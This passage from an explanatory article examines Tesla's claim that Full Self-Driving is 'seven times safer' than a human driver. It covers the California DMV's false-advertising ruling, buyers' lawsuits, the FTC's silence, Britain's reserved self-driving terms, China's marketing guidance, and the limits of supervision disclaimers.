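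"Seven times safer than a human driver" contains three claims, and Tesla's published figures support none of them well. The number seven depends on Tesla's mismatched benchmark. "Safer" suggests fewer deaths and injuries, which Tesla's collision counts don't measure. "Than a human driver" leaves out the human who was supervising. Tesla's data could support the claim that Teslas using FSD had about half as many major collisions per mile as manually driven Teslas on a similar mix of roads, before adjusting for differences in drivers, cars and conditions.

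### California's case against Tesla

The best-known ruling on Tesla's advertising concerned the names of its products. According to the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), Tesla had used the labels "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" in its marketing since May 2021. It had also written that the system was designed for trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The DMV alleged that this marketing presented the cars as able, or potentially able, to drive themselves when they could not. It filed accusations against Tesla's manufacturer and dealer licences in November 2023.

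Tesla replied that the DMV had known about the names since 2014 and 2016 and had implicitly approved them by doing nothing, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023). It also argued that the case violated its right to free speech. According to WardsAuto's *Tesla faces sales pause in California amid autonomous probe*, Tesla described "self-driving" as "aspirational" rather than deceptive. Administrative law judge Juliet Cox refused to dismiss the case in June 2024.

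After a five-day hearing in July 2025, the judge issued a proposed decision against Tesla, and the DMV adopted its findings on 16 December. Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling* quotes the reasoning that "Autopilot" followed "a long but unlawful tradition" of using ambiguity to mislead consumers, and that "Full Self-Driving" was "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual".

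The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturer and dealer licences for 30 days. The DMV permanently stayed the manufacturer suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to fix its use of "Autopilot" or have its dealer licence suspended for 30 days. Tesla had already replaced "Full Self-Driving Capability" with "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". On 17 February 2026 the DMV announced in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its Californian marketing, so there would be no suspension.

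By then, Tesla was contesting the finding anyway. In a complaint dated 13 February, it argued that the DMV had never proved that customers were confused about whether the cars needed a driver. Konnath (2026) reports in *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser* that the company asked a Los Angeles court to vacate the order, calling it "deeply flawed".

Tesla fairly objects that the agency that accused it also made the final decision, although a judge from a separate state office heard the evidence. Its argument about confusion is weaker. Electrek, which is often critical of Tesla, reports that a poll by the company's own expert found roughly a third of buyers at least partly confused by the names. Such evidence matters more for "Autopilot", since people can reasonably disagree about what an autopilot does, than for "Full Self-Driving Capability", which the judge found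 false on its face.

The case was about what the names implied the cars could do, not about Tesla's crash statistics. A car that can't drive itself might still crash less often with a driver supervising than a car without the system. The ruling therefore doesn't show that "seven times safer" is false, and Tesla's compliance with it doesn't make the number more reliable.

### Buyers' lawsuits and the FTC

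In a separate lawsuit, also about capability, Californian buyers say Tesla misled them by stating on its website that cars sold since October 2016 had all the hardware needed for full self-driving. A federal judge allowed thousands of them to sue together, but an appeals court reversed that on 16 October 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). The appeals court found that the buyers couldn't show they had all seen the statement. It didn't decide whether the statement was false, and the case continues. The buyers have since asked the full appeals court to step in, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*.

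The crash statistics themselves have had less legal scrutiny. In 2026, NHTSA referred Reuters's questions about Tesla's safety claims to the FTC, which declined to comment on the statistics and, as of late May, had brought no enforcement action against Tesla. The lack of action doesn't imply endorsement, because the FTC said in its 1984 statement that it would rarely make such investigations public before they were complete. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether it is examining the claims or ignoring them.

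NHTSA understands crash data but left questions about the advertising to the FTC. The FTC can demand Tesla's evidence but hasn't publicly done so.

### Reserved words in Britain and China

British law regulates names more directly. *Part 4 Marketing restrictions* (2024) of the Automated Vehicles Act lets the government reserve certain words for vehicles it has authorised as self-driving. A business commits an offence if it uses a reserved word to promote any other vehicle to potential users. The offence doesn't apply to an owner who calls their car "self-driving" on a forum, because they aren't acting in the course of business.

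The offence had no effect until the government specified which terms it covered. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* reports that ministers put the regulations before Parliament on 7 July 2026, to take effect on 7 January 2027. Connected Automated Driving's *New regulation to protect terms used to describe self-driving vehicles* lists the eight terms: "automated", "automated driving", "autonomous", "autonomous driving", "drive autonomously", "drive itself", "driverless" and "self-driving".

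The list doesn't include terms such as "Autopilot", "robotaxi" and "AI driver", but a second offence covers marketing that is likely to confuse people about whether a vehicle can drive itself. Under Schedule 5 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the government can also ask a court for an injunction against a company that seems likely to commit either offence, even before customers see the advertisement.

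The restriction also covers vehicle equipment, according to the explanatory note in the Department for Transport's draft *Automated Vehicles (Marketing Restrictions) Regulations*. It could therefore apply to an add-on such as a comma four if a business promoted the device in Britain as "self-driving".

Chinese regulators acted sooner and less formally. In April 2025, a few weeks after a fatal crash involving a Xiaomi car with driver assistance, the industry ministry called in nearly 60 carmaker representatives. It told them not to use terms such as "autonomous driving" and "smart driving" in advertisements for driver assistance, according to a transcript that Reuters saw. That August, the ministry and the market regulator published a draft notice that would also stop companies from using names or marketing to suggest that customers could treat driver assistance as automated driving.

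The British list and the Chinese instruction are easier to enforce than a general ban on misleading advertising, because an official can check an advertisement for a forbidden word without surveying customers. But a company can obey both and still exaggerate its crash record. "Seven times fewer collisions" contains none of Britain's eight terms. Someone would still have to challenge such a claim under the general rules on misleading advertising and examine the data.

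Tesla adopted the name "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe but kept "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" on its American site, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026). Salisbury's *Tesla Assisted Driving the FSD rebrand aims to unlock Europe* (2026) suggests that the new name could also help Tesla win approval in Britain.

### What a disclaimer can fix

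Tesla warns on its website that FSD's current features "require active driver supervision and do not make the vehicle autonomous". The warning is accurate and makes clear to drivers who is responsible. Whether it corrects a misleading impression depends on what else drivers have seen and whether they notice the warning.

The FTC tested two disclaimers in testimonial advertisements. One was "Results not typical", and the other said that the testimonials came from a few people and that readers were unlikely to have similar results. Both were clear and prominent, but neither did enough to stop people from thinking the results were typical. The research shows that people can read a disclaimer and still believe the claim beside it, but it didn't involve cars, so it can't show how well a supervision warning works. Britain's Law Commissions, which advised on the new law, also concluded that warnings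 and disclaimers wouldn't be enough, according to Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act*.

Under the FTC's guidance, nothing else in an advertisement should contradict a disclosure. Outside its advertisements, Tesla's executives have often undercut the company's warning. In July 2025 its chief financial officer compared FSD to "a personal chauffeur", and a chauffeur's passenger doesn't have to watch the road. That November, Musk told shareholders that Tesla was almost comfortable letting drivers text and would "essentially" allow it within a month or two, but it still hadn't six months later. Tesla has often cited its disclaimers when sued over serious crashes.

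Putting "(Supervised)" in the product's name is better than putting it in the fine print, because anyone who sees the name sees the warning. California accepted that change. In Britain it probably wouldn't be enough, because the name would still contain the reserved term "self-driving".

A supervision warning cannot correct a misleading crash statistic, because it does not address how safe the system is. A driver may understand that they must watch the road and still believe that FSD makes them seven times safer. To correct that belief, Tesla would have to put the like-for-like figure beside the claim or replace the claim with it.

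The belief matters because it could change how people supervise. Senators Markey and Blumenthal made this argument in their letter to NHTSA, and Britain's transport department gave over-reliance as one reason for reserving the terms. Suppose a system makes a dangerous error every 50,000 miles and its drivers miss one in 100. It would crash once every 5 million miles, about the rate Tesla reports for FSD. If advertising relaxed the drivers so that they missed two in 100, it would crash every 2.5 million miles and lose its advantage, since that is roughly the rate for manually driven Teslas on the same mix of roads.

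That is only an illustration, and there is little evidence that advertising has this effect on the road. The poll in the California case measured what buyers thought the names meant, not how they drove, and the studies of inattentive drivers didn't separate the effect of marketing from that of uneventful driving. Tesla could test this directly by showing half of its new FSD customers the sevenfold claim and the other half the like-for-like figure, then using the cars' driver-monitoring cameras to compare how often each group looked away from the road.
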